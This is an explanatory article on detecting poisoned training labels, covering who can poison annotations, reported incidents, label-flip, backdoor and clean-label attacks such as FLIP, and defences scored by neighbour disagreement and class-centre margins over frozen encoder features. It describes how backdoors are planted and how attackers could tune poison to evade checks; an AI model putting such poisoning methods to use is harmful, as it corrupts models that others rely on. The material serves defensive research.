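# Detecting Poisoned Training Labels with Outlier and Inconsistency Checks

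## Who can poison annotations, and what the defender sees

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples paired with answers, called annotations. An annotation might label a photograph "truck", mark an email as spam, or record which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The model learns to reproduce annotations whether they are right or wrong. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns. Poisoned annotations are labels, captions or preference judgements that someone has made wrong for this purpose.

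Defenders can look for such annotations with label checks, which score each annotation by how badly it fits the data. A photograph of a truck labeled "deer" still looks like the other trucks, so comparing it with them can expose the wrong label. How well this works depends a good deal on who supplied the label and what they wanted it to do.

### Where labels come from

Human workers must sort and annotate thousands of examples before a generative system can learn to write an autopsy report, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Crowd-sourcing platforms supply this labour in bulk. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) cites ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled by hand. Anyone can join such a platform and earn a small fee for labelling images. Customers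 expect some noise because label quality varies, so a group of colluding workers can hide poisoned labels in it. These workers control only the labels they send back, though, because the customer owns the images.

Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" network on the predictions of a "teacher", which may be a model shared by someone else. Whoever built the teacher controls all of the student's training labels, and can adjust them more finely than a crowd worker could, because a teacher can return a probability for each class instead of one word. The developer again controls the images.

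Captions scraped from the web give outsiders more opportunity to poison annotations. Developers of image-and-text models collect pictures with their accompanying text and use the text as the annotation. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how outsiders can place corrupted data online and wait for bots to collect it. A page's owner controls both the picture and the caption, and ownership can change after a dataset's makers have looked at the page. PromptRiskDB, a database of AI security threats, summarises research that found enough expired domains on sale for a buyer to poison each of ten popular web-scale datasets.

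Preference raters compare a chatbot's replies and mark the better one, and developers train language models on the results. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors. A rater who only chooses between replies controls only the judgement. Some contractors lost their jobs for secretly letting an AI do their work, so a label that a company believes is human may come from a teacher model it never chose.

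### Incidents outside the laboratory

The clearest record of deliberate mislabelling comes from spam filtering. Gmail's filter uses reports from its users, so anyone with an account can add a label by pressing "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by Google's head of anti-abuse research, describes groups of spammers reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. It gives no figure for the effect on the filter.

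Antivirus companies have had a related problem with false verdicts spreading among them. VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many scanners, shares the results with the vendors, and some vendors copied them. Silicon UK's *Kaspersky Denies 'False Positive' Campaign Against Rivals* describes a test in which the Russian firm Kaspersky labelled ten harmless files as dangerous, and other companies flagged all ten within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts the number at 20 and says it made the experiment public afterwards. Its competitor Dr.Web ran experiments with the same purpose, according to Krebs on Security (2015). Former employees, speaking anonymously to Reuters, accused Kaspersky of going beyond experiments and deliberately tricking its rivals. The company denied this and said it was among the victims in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused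 a string of false detections. This is evidence that false labels spread readily between organisations, but not that they made a trained model go wrong.

In a VirusTotal case recorded by AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, someone turned one ransomware file into many variants. Some of the variants could not run, but scanners still assigned them to the same ransomware family. Android malware detectors learn from crowd-sourced antivirus labels, and *Trust under siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) shows in an experiment that an attacker can push those labels towards "malicious" for harmless apps.

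In the most recent testimony, a preference rater who has worked as a contractor for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst reply on purpose, to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. This is one anonymous source, who doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a deliberate campaign, but one that feeds faulty code to web crawlers and doesn't alter labels. People do set labels wrong on purpose, but none of these accounts measures what the wrong labels did to a trained model. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

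### Four kinds of bad data

Suppose a model sorts photographs into ten classes, including trucks and deer. A tired worker marks a blurred truck as a car. This is random labelling error, which is unintentional and occurs in every large dataset. A label check will flag it along with any poisoned labels.

Suppose a worker labels several hundred clear photographs of trucks as deer so that the trained model misclassifies ordinary trucks. This is a label flip, which replaces the correct label and leaves the photograph unchanged. The attacker wants to lower accuracy, either overall or on chosen inputs. Goldblum and colleagues call these untargeted and targeted attacks. Broad damage lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly, so a developer who tests the model on ordinary trucks will notice the errors.

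A backdoor avoids that because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Usually the attacker alters both inputs and labels, for instance by stamping a small pattern on photographs of trucks and labelling them "deer". For text, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech that contains a trigger and is labelled "no hate speech". Anyone who reads the tweet can see that the label is wrong. In a label-only backdoor, the attacker changes only the labels on some photographs. The trigger appears nowhere in the training set, yet the trained model still answers "deer" when given a photograph of a truck with the pattern on it.

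In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the inputs but leaves their labels correct, so a person who audits the labels will find no errors. For example, the attacker adds a faint trigger pattern to photographs of deer that are labeled "deer", and the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. In *Checkerboard* (2026), altering 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set, was enough to give an attack success rate (the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output) of up to 95.72%.

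Published taxonomies mainly classify attacks by whether the poisoned samples have wrong or correct labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, sorts backdoors into "dirty-label" and "clean-label", and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly divides attacks by whether the attacker controls the labels of the poisoned samples. Label-only backdoors fit awkwardly into these schemes because they have wrong labels but unaltered inputs.

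### Why clean images seemed safe

In a standard backdoor attack, the network learns to connect a trigger with a target label by seeing them together many times. Training images without the trigger seem to leave nothing to connect, and distillation appeared to confirm this. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher whose backdoor worked on 99.9% of triggered images, then used its predictions to label clean images for a student. The student's backdoor worked on only 0.2%. Results like this led researchers to treat distillation as a defence. In March 2025, NIST still wrote that backdoor attacks require control of training and testing data "to insert the backdoor pattern".

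Jha and colleagues built FLIP, an attack that changes only labels, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 2% of the labels changed, attack success reached 99.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A version for teacher models also passed the backdoor to student models trained on clean images. Securing the images therefore doesn't protect against a dishonest annotator.

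The headline figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the network and the training images and attacked only trucks. The network was ResNet-32, and the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. With the same 1,000 flips, success was 81.2% on ResNet-18 and 48.0% on VGG-19, and only 21.2% on ResNet-32 when the trigger was three changed pixels. The attack could still succeed without knowledge of the exact network, since 1,500 flips prepared against ResNet-32 gave 98% success on ResNet-18. Simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip needed roughly ten times as many flips.

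Dey and Islam (2026) independently repeated part of this work in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. With the wave pattern, they got 99.7% success from 1,500 flips, practically the published number. With a trigger of small patches, their single run reached 32.4%, against a published 99.9%. The attack works, but its strength varies with the trigger and the setup. SPECTRE, a defence that searches a trained model's activations, largely removed the attack in tests by Jha and colleagues.

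### The defender's position

Dey and Islam give the defender no data beyond the training images and their labels. The defender has no trusted set, which is a small group of examples with verified labels, and does not know the trigger, the classes involved, or whether an attack took place. A drop of 1.8 points in clean accuracy is little help, because the defender has no correctly labelled copy of the data to compare against. The only outside resource is a frozen encoder, a pretrained network that turns images into numbers and has never been trained on these labels.

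The defender also doesn't know the poison rate, which makes it hard to set a removal budget, the number or share of examples they are willing to delete. Deleting 5% of a clean dataset only discards good data, while deleting 1% of a dataset with 3% poison leaves most of the poison in place.

FLIP can spread its poison across several classes and wrong labels, so a defender cannot safely limit the search to one of each. In one truck-to-deer set of 1,500 flips, Dey and Islam counted 1,297 on photographs of trucks and 1,209 that carried the label "deer". A search confined to trucks labelled as deer would have missed at least 291 flips.

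Real organisations sometimes know more than the defender in this model. A company that buys labels can often tell which account supplied each one, and Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples any single user can contribute. An attacker may also know the defence and design the poison to avoid it, so a check that catches ordinary label flips may fail against such an adaptive attacker.

### Ten photographs and the measures

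To check labels, a defender has to compare examples. Comparing pixels works poorly because two photographs of the same truck can differ in nearly every pixel. Defenders therefore compare features, the numbers that a layer of a neural network produces for an input. Each example becomes a list of numbers, and the space of such lists is called the feature space. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but the ten invented photographs below have one number each, so that readers can check the distances by subtraction. Six of the ten are labeled "deer", but two of those six, D and I, are trucks whose labels an attacker has flipped.

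| Photo | Shows | Label | Feature | Neighbour disagreement | Class-centre margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deer | deer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | deer | deer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | deer | deer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | truck | deer | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| E | deer | deer | 12 | 2/3 | 0 |
| F | truck | truck | 15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| G | truck | truck | 16 | 1/3 | 0 |
| H | truck | truck | 18 | 1/3 | 0 |
| I | truck | deer | 19 | 1 | 10.4 |
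| J | truck | truck | 22 | 1/3 | 0 |

An example's nearest neighbours are the examples closest to it. Its neighbour disagreement is the share of those neighbours with a different label. If we use three neighbours per example, the nearest neighbours of photo I (at 19) are H, G and J. All three are labelled "truck" and I is labelled "deer", so I's neighbour disagreement is 1.

A cluster is a group of examples that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Photographs F to J form a cluster at the upper end of the scale, and I is the only one of them labelled "deer". The class-centre margin compares each photograph with the average of each class instead of with its neighbours. The six photographs labelled "deer" average 7.33 and the four labelled "truck" average 17.75. Photograph I lies 11.67 from the deer centre and 1.25 from the truck centre, so its margin is the difference, 10.4. Every other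 photograph lies nearest to the centre of its own class and scores zero.

If the defender flags every example with a neighbour disagreement above one half, they catch the poisoned example I but also flag example E, a correctly labelled deer standing beside a road. Recall, the share of poisoned examples flagged, is one out of two, or 50%. The false positive rate, the share of clean examples flagged, is one out of eight, or 12.5%. Flagging every example with a margin above zero catches only example I, which gives the same recall with no false positives.

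Both figures depend on the chosen cut-off. To evaluate a score without choosing a cut-off, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Here, neighbour disagreement gets 0.59 and the class-centre margin gets 0.75.

AUROC can make a check look better than it is when poison is rare. In a dataset of 50,000 examples with 1,500 poisoned, a check with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 1,350 poisoned examples and 4,850 clean ones. Deleting everything it flags would therefore remove good data nearly four times out of five. AUPRC reflects this problem because it averages precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, over the different levels of recall. Random guessing would score an AUPRC of about 0.03 on this dataset. Researchers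 can calculate all of these numbers because they know which examples are poisoned, but a defender in the field doesn't have that information.

Clean accuracy and attack success are measured later, on the model that the defender trains on the remaining data. Attack success does not fall to zero even with perfect labels, because a clean model still makes mistakes. Dey and Islam measured these mistakes at 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats, and a defence is unlikely to get below those rates.

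Neither score flagged photo D. It shows a truck, but its feature value of 7 puts it among the deer, where its false label does not stand out. A different network might have given it a value of 17. At least two of its three nearest neighbours would then have been labelled "truck", and the same neighbour score would have flagged it.

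## Choosing the features in which labels are checked

The defender has to choose which network supplies the features. The model the defender already plans to train is a poor choice for label checks, because training fits its features to the labels under suspicion. Its advantage is that it seems to require the least extra computation, since it turns every training photograph into features anyway.

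### How training hides a false label

A classifier such as ResNet-32 picks a class by applying a linear rule to a photograph's features. Training adjusts the whole network until the rule reproduces the assigned labels. When a photograph of a truck is labeled "deer", the rule can reproduce that label only if the photograph's features lie on the deer side of the boundary, so training moves them there.

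In the ten-photograph example, photo I stood out because it lay among the trucks. Suppose training on its false label moves it from 19 to 5. Its nearest neighbours are then C, D and B, all labelled "deer", and both of its scores fall to zero. Jha and colleagues plotted this kind of movement for their own attack and found that the features of the flipped photographs began to merge with those of the target class as training went on.

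Ordinary labelling mistakes also make features learned from the labels less useful for checking them. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) compared two neighbour checks on CIFAR-10, using labels from Mechanical Turk workers. About 16% of the labels were wrong. The older check, Deep k-NN, looked for neighbours in the outputs of a network trained on the noisy labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 56.2 out of 100. A check using features from a network trained on the images alone scored 82.3. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and had about 40% wrong labels in this test, the scores were 57.4 and 73.2 respectively. Poisoned labels are usually much rarer than this, and an attacker chooses where to put them, so these results are only weak evidence of how the checks would perform under attack.

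### The same check in four feature spaces

Dey and Islam tested how the choice of features affects the detection of label-only backdoors. They took CIFAR-10 with 1,500 of its 50,000 labels flipped by FLIP and ran the same checks on the same labels with different features. One set of flips makes a ResNet-32 classify trucks with the trigger as deer (truck→deer), and another makes it classify dogs as cats (dog→cat).

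Two of the four feature spaces come from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-32, which gives 64 numbers per photograph. One copy of the network was trained on the poisoned labels and the other on the correct ones. The other two feature spaces come from frozen versions of DINOv2, a public image encoder. The smaller version has 22 million parameters and gives 384 numbers per photograph, and the larger has 87 million parameters and gives 768. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 without labels. A "student" network receives one crop of a picture and is trained to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives another crop. This training doesn't use CIFAR-10's labels, so flipping them cannot change any photograph's features.

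On dog→cat, neighbour disagreement with 20 neighbours had an AUROC of 0.546 using the poisoned model's features, barely better than chance. The AUROC was 0.967 using features from the small DINOv2 encoder and 0.995 using those from the network trained with correct labels.

The AUPRC figures show clearer differences between the feature spaces. Each cell below gives the truck→deer result first and the dog→cat result second. Random guessing would score about 0.03. The similarity margin is a variant of the neighbour check that uses how close the neighbours are. The trimmed margin recomputes each class centre after dropping the fifth of the class furthest from it.

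| Score | ResNet-32, poisoned labels | ResNet-32, correct labels | DINOv2, small | DINOv2, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.52 |
| Neighbour similarity margin | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| Class-centre margin | 0.22 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.85 |
| Trimmed class-centre margin | 0.27 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.87 |

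None of the four scores works well on the poisoned model's features, and all are nearly useless on dog→cat. Switching to the small DINOv2 encoder raises the trimmed margin's AUPRC by 0.710 on truck→deer and 0.686 on dog→cat. Resampling the photographs gives 95% intervals of about two points either side, which don't cover variation between attacks or training runs.

No score works well on bad features, but on good features the choice of score still matters a lot. In Dey and Islam's table, moving neighbour disagreement from the poisoned features to the small DINOv2 encoder raises AUPRC on truck→deer from 0.26 to 0.61. Staying on DINOv2 and switching to the trimmed margin raises it to 0.98, a gain at least as large. The table therefore supports their conclusion that the feature space decides the result, but not their conclusion that the choice of score matters much less.

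### What the clean-label control rules out

The checks do worse on the poisoned network's features because that network fitted the poisoned labels. They work almost perfectly on the control, a network trained on correct labels with the same architecture, photographs, training recipe and number of features (64). Without this control, the gap between ResNet-32 and DINOv2 could be due to DINOv2 being a much bigger network that learned from far more pictures, and 64 numbers from a small classifier might be too few to support a label check.

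The control cannot serve as a defence, because a defender who had the correct labels would train on them and have nothing to check. Its near-perfect scores also overstate what label-trained features can normally do. Zhu and colleagues point out that a network trained on a dataset's true labels has memorised them, so nearly every photograph lands among others of its true class. The control compares a network fitted to the true labels with one fitted to the poisoned labels. It does not test how well features would work if they were learned from correct labels on another dataset.

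Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024) offer an independent comparison in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, although their attacks put triggers in the training images as well as changing labels. They ran one defence on CIFAR-10 with features from three sources: ordinary training on the poisoned labels; CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions; and an encoder trained on the poisoned images without labels. Against an attack that blends a faint picture into each image, the retrained model had attack success rates of 76.4%, 0.88% and 0.77%, respectively. For a small patch trigger, the rates were 6.0%, 0.10% and 0.14%. Against an attack that warps the image, however, the label-trained features did slightly better than the other two, at 0.42% against 0.81% and 1.35%. Features fitted to poisoned labels can therefore work against some backdoors, but a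 defender cannot know in advance which kind is present.

Frozen features help to find flipped labels, but a classifier trained on those features can still be poisoned. Jha and colleagues trained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer on labels they had poisoned to attack a small ResNet. With 1,500 flipped labels, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time.

### Training loss as a warning sign

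A defender who has already trained the model can use each example's training loss as a suspicion score without extra computation. The loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the assigned label. A false label is usually harder to fit, so a high loss is a common sign of a labelling mistake.

Dey and Islam found that this works moderately well for truck→deer (AUROC 0.893, AUPRC 0.355) and less well for dog→cat (AUROC 0.757, AUPRC 0.102). Replacing the loss with the margin between the assigned class and the highest-scoring other class changed little. A defender who deleted the highest-loss examples until 90% of the flips were gone would also delete 14,382 correctly labelled photographs on truck→deer (30% of them) and 29,393 on dog→cat (61%). Using the trimmed class-centre margin on the small DINOv2 encoder to remove the same share of flips would delete only 69 and 2,082 correctly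 labelled photographs, respectively.

Loss still beat all four feature-based scores when all were computed from the same poisoned network. Dey and Islam suggest that the loss still partly reflects which labels the network had trouble fitting, while training has already shifted the features to fit those labels. Loss is therefore the better choice for a defender with no usable encoder, though both kinds of score are weak.

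### Larger encoders and what they cost

The larger DINOv2 encoder improved every score on both pairs. The trimmed margin gained only 0.018 AUPRC on truck→deer, because it was already close to the maximum, and 0.143 on dog→cat. Dogs and cats look more alike than trucks and deer, so it makes sense that finer features help more on that pair.

Dey and Islam timed each step on the full training set. Training the ResNet-32 took 3,372 seconds. Running the small encoder over all 50,000 photographs took 278 seconds, and scoring them with the trimmed margin took less than a tenth of a second. Checking the labels and then training on the remaining data therefore takes as long as 1.08 training runs. SPECTRE takes 2.00 runs, because the defender must train one model on the poisoned data to search it, then train again after deleting the suspected examples. With the larger encoder, which needs 1,190 seconds,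 the label check and training together would take about 1.35 runs.

That comparison applies to a defender who checks the data before training anything. Someone who becomes suspicious after training a model has already done SPECTRE's first run. SPECTRE then needs one more run plus two seconds of scoring, while the frozen-encoder check takes as long as 1.08 runs, so the frozen-encoder check is no longer faster. The timings come from one shared computing cluster, and the ratio would change with the size of the model. But the encoder's features don't depend on the labels, so the defender can store them and reuse them whenever new labels arrive for the same images.

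### Familiar pictures

The most serious doubt about these results is that DINOv2 was already very good at CIFAR-10. Assigning each photograph the class of its nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features gives the right answer 96.3% of the time. Dey and Islam list this first among the limitations of their work. Their encoder doesn't use the labels, but it was trained on many pictures of the same kinds of things, such as trucks and dogs.

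It is partly unclear how much contact the encoder had with CIFAR-10 during training. Oquab and colleagues built a training set of 142 million images, mostly by searching the web for pictures similar to those in existing research datasets. It includes all 14 million images of ImageNet-22k. One list in their appendix marks CIFAR-10 as a dataset used to guide the search, but another list, of the training set's contents, omits it. They removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images. Even so, a check on CIFAR-10 relies on the encoder to group kinds of everyday objects that were common in its training data.

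Other subjects may not group so neatly. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (a 2023 study of DINOv2 on radiology) says the training set probably contained very few medical images or none. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 does poorly on certain categories and suggests that its training data may have included few examples of them. An encoder can also do poorly on only part of a dataset. When Oquab and colleagues tested DINOv2 on photographs of household objects around the world, accuracy was 89.7% for homes in Europe and 74.0% for homes in Africa. A label check on such a collection could flag many correct labels from African homes because the encoder represents those objects poorly.

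Dey and Islam's study covers one dataset, one victim architecture, one poison rate of 3% and one trigger that worked properly. They did not test medical scans, satellite pictures or industrial inspection. Results on human labelling errors in CIFAR-100 and on triggered-image attacks also support avoiding the poisoned model's features, but the evidence for DINOv2 in particular comes from pictures that its training prepared it well for.

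No encoder works best on every dataset. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, ran one neighbour check with five encoders on objects cropped from photographs. On a cleaned dataset of 43,294 objects, the check flagged 1,794 with DINOv2 and 4,671 with an older ResNet-34, but found almost the same number of real mislabels, 18 and 20, so the main benefit of DINOv2 was fewer false alarms. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the check found the fewest mislabels with DINOv2, 407, and the most with a CLIP encoder, 655. All five encoders together found 1,195. Most of the 655 came from an ambiguous class called "Don't Care", so the KITTI totals are weak evidence of how well the encoders detect clear-cut errors.

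The differences can be far larger under attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned image-and-text data and tests it with several encoders. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, recall was 100% with one version of CLIP and 1% with another. Against the C² Attack, switching from the first version to the second raised recall from 0% to 99.58%. A defender who chose between these encoders by testing them against only one of the attacks would have missed nearly all the data poisoned by the other.

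### Testing an encoder before relying on it

The first test needs no verified labels. The defender predicts each example's label from its nearest neighbours and counts, for each class, how often the prediction matches the assigned label. With 3% of labels poisoned, even an ideal encoder would give only about 97% agreement. A class with much lower agreement than the others is worth inspecting by hand, because either its labels are wrong or the encoder does not separate it from another class.

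Zhu and colleagues measure the quality of features by the probability that an example and its k nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class. Using more neighbours averages out wrong labels, but it also makes the group more likely to include other classes. In their worked example, up to 40% of labels are wrong and 20% of groups of five neighbours are mixed, meaning they contain more than one true class. Going from five neighbours to twenty improves the guaranteed accuracy of the neighbours' vote only if fewer than 47% of the larger groups are mixed. A defender can estimate how often groups are mixed by viewing a hundred photographs alongside their nearest neighbours and counting the mixed groups.

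A more direct test is to plant some false labels. Suppose a defender with 10,000 photographs flips 300 labels at random and runs the check. It flags 700 examples, including 240 of the planted flips, so recall on the planted flips is 80%. The other 460 flags are mostly false alarms, but some may be accidental labeling mistakes or poison, so the false positive rate is at most 4.7%. The defender then restores the 300 labels.

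The planted flips should resemble the expected attack. Sieberichs and colleagues found that their check did well when 40% of labels were wrong but poorly at low error rates, where false alarms outnumbered the real errors, so a test with 40% planted errors would overstate how well the check finds 3% poison. Flips between dogs and cats were also harder to find than flips between trucks and deer, so a defender who planted flips only between very different classes would overestimate the check. Random planting also cannot imitate an attacker who knows the encoder and selects photographs that already look like the false class, so a good result is best read as an upper limit on how well the check would do against a real attack.

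Repeating the test with a second encoder trained on different data is useful. Manual review can sensibly begin with the examples that both encoders flag, while those flagged by only one show how much the results depend on the choice of encoder. A second encoder also gives some protection if a downloaded encoder has been compromised. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes how pretrained encoders can carry backdoors, partly because they are trained on huge amounts of internet data.

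If no public encoder passes, the defender can train one. Zhu and colleagues and Sabolić and colleagues both trained encoders on the suspect dataset's own images and ignored its labels. This suits label-only attacks especially well, since the images are clean and the training doesn't use the poisoned labels. It requires an extra training run and enough images to learn from. *SAGE* (2026) instead trains its encoder on the labels of a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same class end up close together. It doesn't use a ready-made encoder because, according to the paper, developers usually tune those for a linear classifier, whereas this check measures similarity between examples directly.

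## Scoring each label against its neighbours and class centre

Once the defender has features, they need a rule that gives every label a suspicion score. Most current rules come from two older methods for small datasets. One deletes examples that lie far from others with the same label, and the other replaces a label when most nearby examples have a different one.

### Removing outliers within a class

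Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested the first method on a spam filter. Their defender starts with a trusted set of spam and ordinary mail and gives each trusted email an outlier score, such as its distance to the fifth-nearest email in its class. The defender sets the cut-off for each class at the 99th percentile of its scores, then scores each new email against the trusted emails with the same label and deletes it if its score exceeds the cut-off. This also removes roughly 1% of genuine mail, but the defender doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned.

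How well outlier removal worked depended heavily on the attack. On Spambase, a standard collection of emails, a classifier trained on 200 clean emails had a test error of 0.112. An attacker who could choose the contents of the malicious emails raised the error to 0.195 with 20% poison, and removing outliers brought it back to 0.116. An attacker who could only flip the labels of randomly chosen emails raised it to 0.180, and removing outliers lowered it only to 0.149. The emails designed for maximum damage were easy to spot because they had extreme features. The emails with flipped labels were real and, on average, lay closer than the designed ones to genuine members of the class they were labelled as.

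This method also ignores the other classes. In the ten-photograph example, photo I is a truck at 19 with the label "deer", and the nearest other photo labelled "deer" is E at 12. The distance of 7 makes photo I look odd, but the trucks around it don't affect the score. If the attacker also relabels photo H, at 18, as "deer", the distance falls to 1 and photo I looks ordinary. A trusted set prevents this because the attacker can't add anything to it, but many defenders don't have one.

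### Relabelling by neighbours

The second method uses the labels of everything nearby. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, trace it to Wilson (1972), who threw away training examples whose labels did not fit their three nearest neighbours. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, turned it against poisoning, and replaced labels instead of deleting examples. Their algorithm treats each training example as follows:

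1. Find its k nearest neighbours, leaving out the example itself.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of neighbours that carry it.
3. If that share reaches a confidence threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

Suppose an attacker has labelled a photograph of a truck "deer". Eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "truck", one "deer" and one "car". The most common label has a share of 0.8, so the algorithm changes the photograph's label to "truck" if the threshold is 0.6, but leaves the false label in place if the threshold is 0.9.

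Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu tested this relabelling method on three two-class datasets with 100 training examples each. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classifier's error by 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on Spambase. After relabelling, the error was close to its pre-attack level on the cancer records and Spambase, and slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

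A larger k worked better when there was a lot of poison, and a smaller k worked slightly better when there was little or none. The threshold mattered more than k, and raising it protected correct labels but left more of the poison in place. The defender in these tests chose k using trusted examples, and the attacker mostly flipped the labels of examples far from the boundary between the classes, where a false label is easiest to see. The paper leaves to future research both attackers who try to avoid detection and groups of poisoned examples that work together.

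*KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) repeats the relabelling while a network trains. Better labels produce better features, which produce better labels. Under attack, the same process could make the labels worse by spreading flipped labels to their neighbours.

### Neighbour disagreement, Deep k-NN and SimiFeat

Neighbour disagreement is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours that have a different label from it. It gives the example a score instead of a new label. Nine of the truck's ten nearest neighbours have a label other than "deer", so its disagreement is 0.9. The score assumes that an example and its neighbours usually belong to the same true class, and that most of the neighbours have correct labels.

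Deep k-NN, the filter that Bahri and colleagues tested, takes a vote among each example's neighbours in a network's outputs. The defender trains this network on the suspect data, or on trusted data alone if some is available and produces a better network. The filter drops an example if its label is not the most common one among its neighbours, and the defender trains a final network on the rest. The vote can give a different result from a disagreement cut-off of 0.5. If an image labelled "deer" has four neighbours labelled "deer", three "truck" and three "car", its disagreement is 0.6, which is over the cut-off, but the vote keeps it because "deer" is still the most common label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses the same name for a defence that applies the same kind of test to altered images with correct labels.

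Zhu and colleagues present SimiFeat in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*. The earlier comparison of features used its voting version. *LEMoN* (2024), a paper on finding label errors with neighbours in both images and text, notes that this version differs from Deep k-NN only in how it processes and augments the data. It runs the vote 21 times with ten neighbours, each time on randomly altered copies of the images, and flags a label that loses more than half the rounds. Ties are broken at random.

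SimiFeat's ranking version scores how well a label fits, so a low score is suspicious:

score = (share of neighbours with the example's label) ÷ (square root of the sum of all the squared shares)

For the truck labelled "deer", the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is 0.1 ÷ 0.81, or 0.12. The division matters when neighbours are evenly split. Zhu and colleagues compare two examples. In one, the correct label has a share of 0.34 and two other labels have 0.33 each. In the other, a wrong label has a share of 0.4 and the true one has 0.6. Ranking by share alone would put the correct label below the wrong one, but after the division the correct label scores 0.59 and the wrong one 0.55.

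The ranking version also estimates how many labels to flag in each class, using only the features and the given labels. Suppose 6,000 of 50,000 images, or 12%, are labelled "deer", and SimiFeat estimates that 10% of all the images really show deer and that 99% of those have the label "deer". By Bayes' rule, the share of "deer" labels that are correct is 0.99 × 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or 82.5%. SimiFeat then flags the other 17.5% of the "deer" labels, choosing the 1,050 with the lowest scores.

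This calculation assumes that an example and its neighbours have the same true class and the same chance of each kind of labelling error, and that the errors are independent. Ranking does best when these assumptions hold. With 60% of CIFAR-10's labels changed at random, ranking had an F1 score of 95.6 and voting 93.2. With 30% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class changed to one particular other class, ranking scored 62.9 and voting 65.4. Sieberichs and colleagues found that ranking consistently beat voting on objects cropped from photographs. Ranking again did best when wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, but an attacker who wants trucks classified as deer has no reason to spread them that way.

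### The class-centre margin

In the ten-photograph example, the class-centre margin was a difference between two distances. Dey and Islam instead scale each image's features to length 1 and use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is:

margin = (similarity to the most similar class centre) − (similarity to the centre of the assigned class)

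Suppose the truck labelled "deer" has a similarity of 0.80 to the truck centre, 0.60 to the car centre and 0.30 to the deer centre. Its margin is 0.80 − 0.30, or 0.50. If its label were "truck", the margin would be zero.

The defender has to compute the centres from the given labels, so flipped labels shift them. For example, the deer class might contain 5,000 real deer and 1,200 typical trucks mislabelled "deer", about as many as in Dey and Islam's truck→deer set. If the centres are averages, and the original truck and deer centres have equal length and a similarity of 0.30, the flips raise our truck's similarity to the deer centre from 0.30 to 0.45 and reduce its margin to 0.35.

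Trimming is meant to undo this by recomputing each centre without the furthest 20% of its class. Here it drops 1,240 of the 6,200 images labelled "deer". If all 1,200 trucks are among them, the margin returns to about 0.50. Trimming affects only the centres, and every image still gets a score. Dey and Islam used 20% because it was the first value they tried, and they did not test others. If an attack filled 40% of a class with mislabelled images, many of them would remain in the average after trimming.

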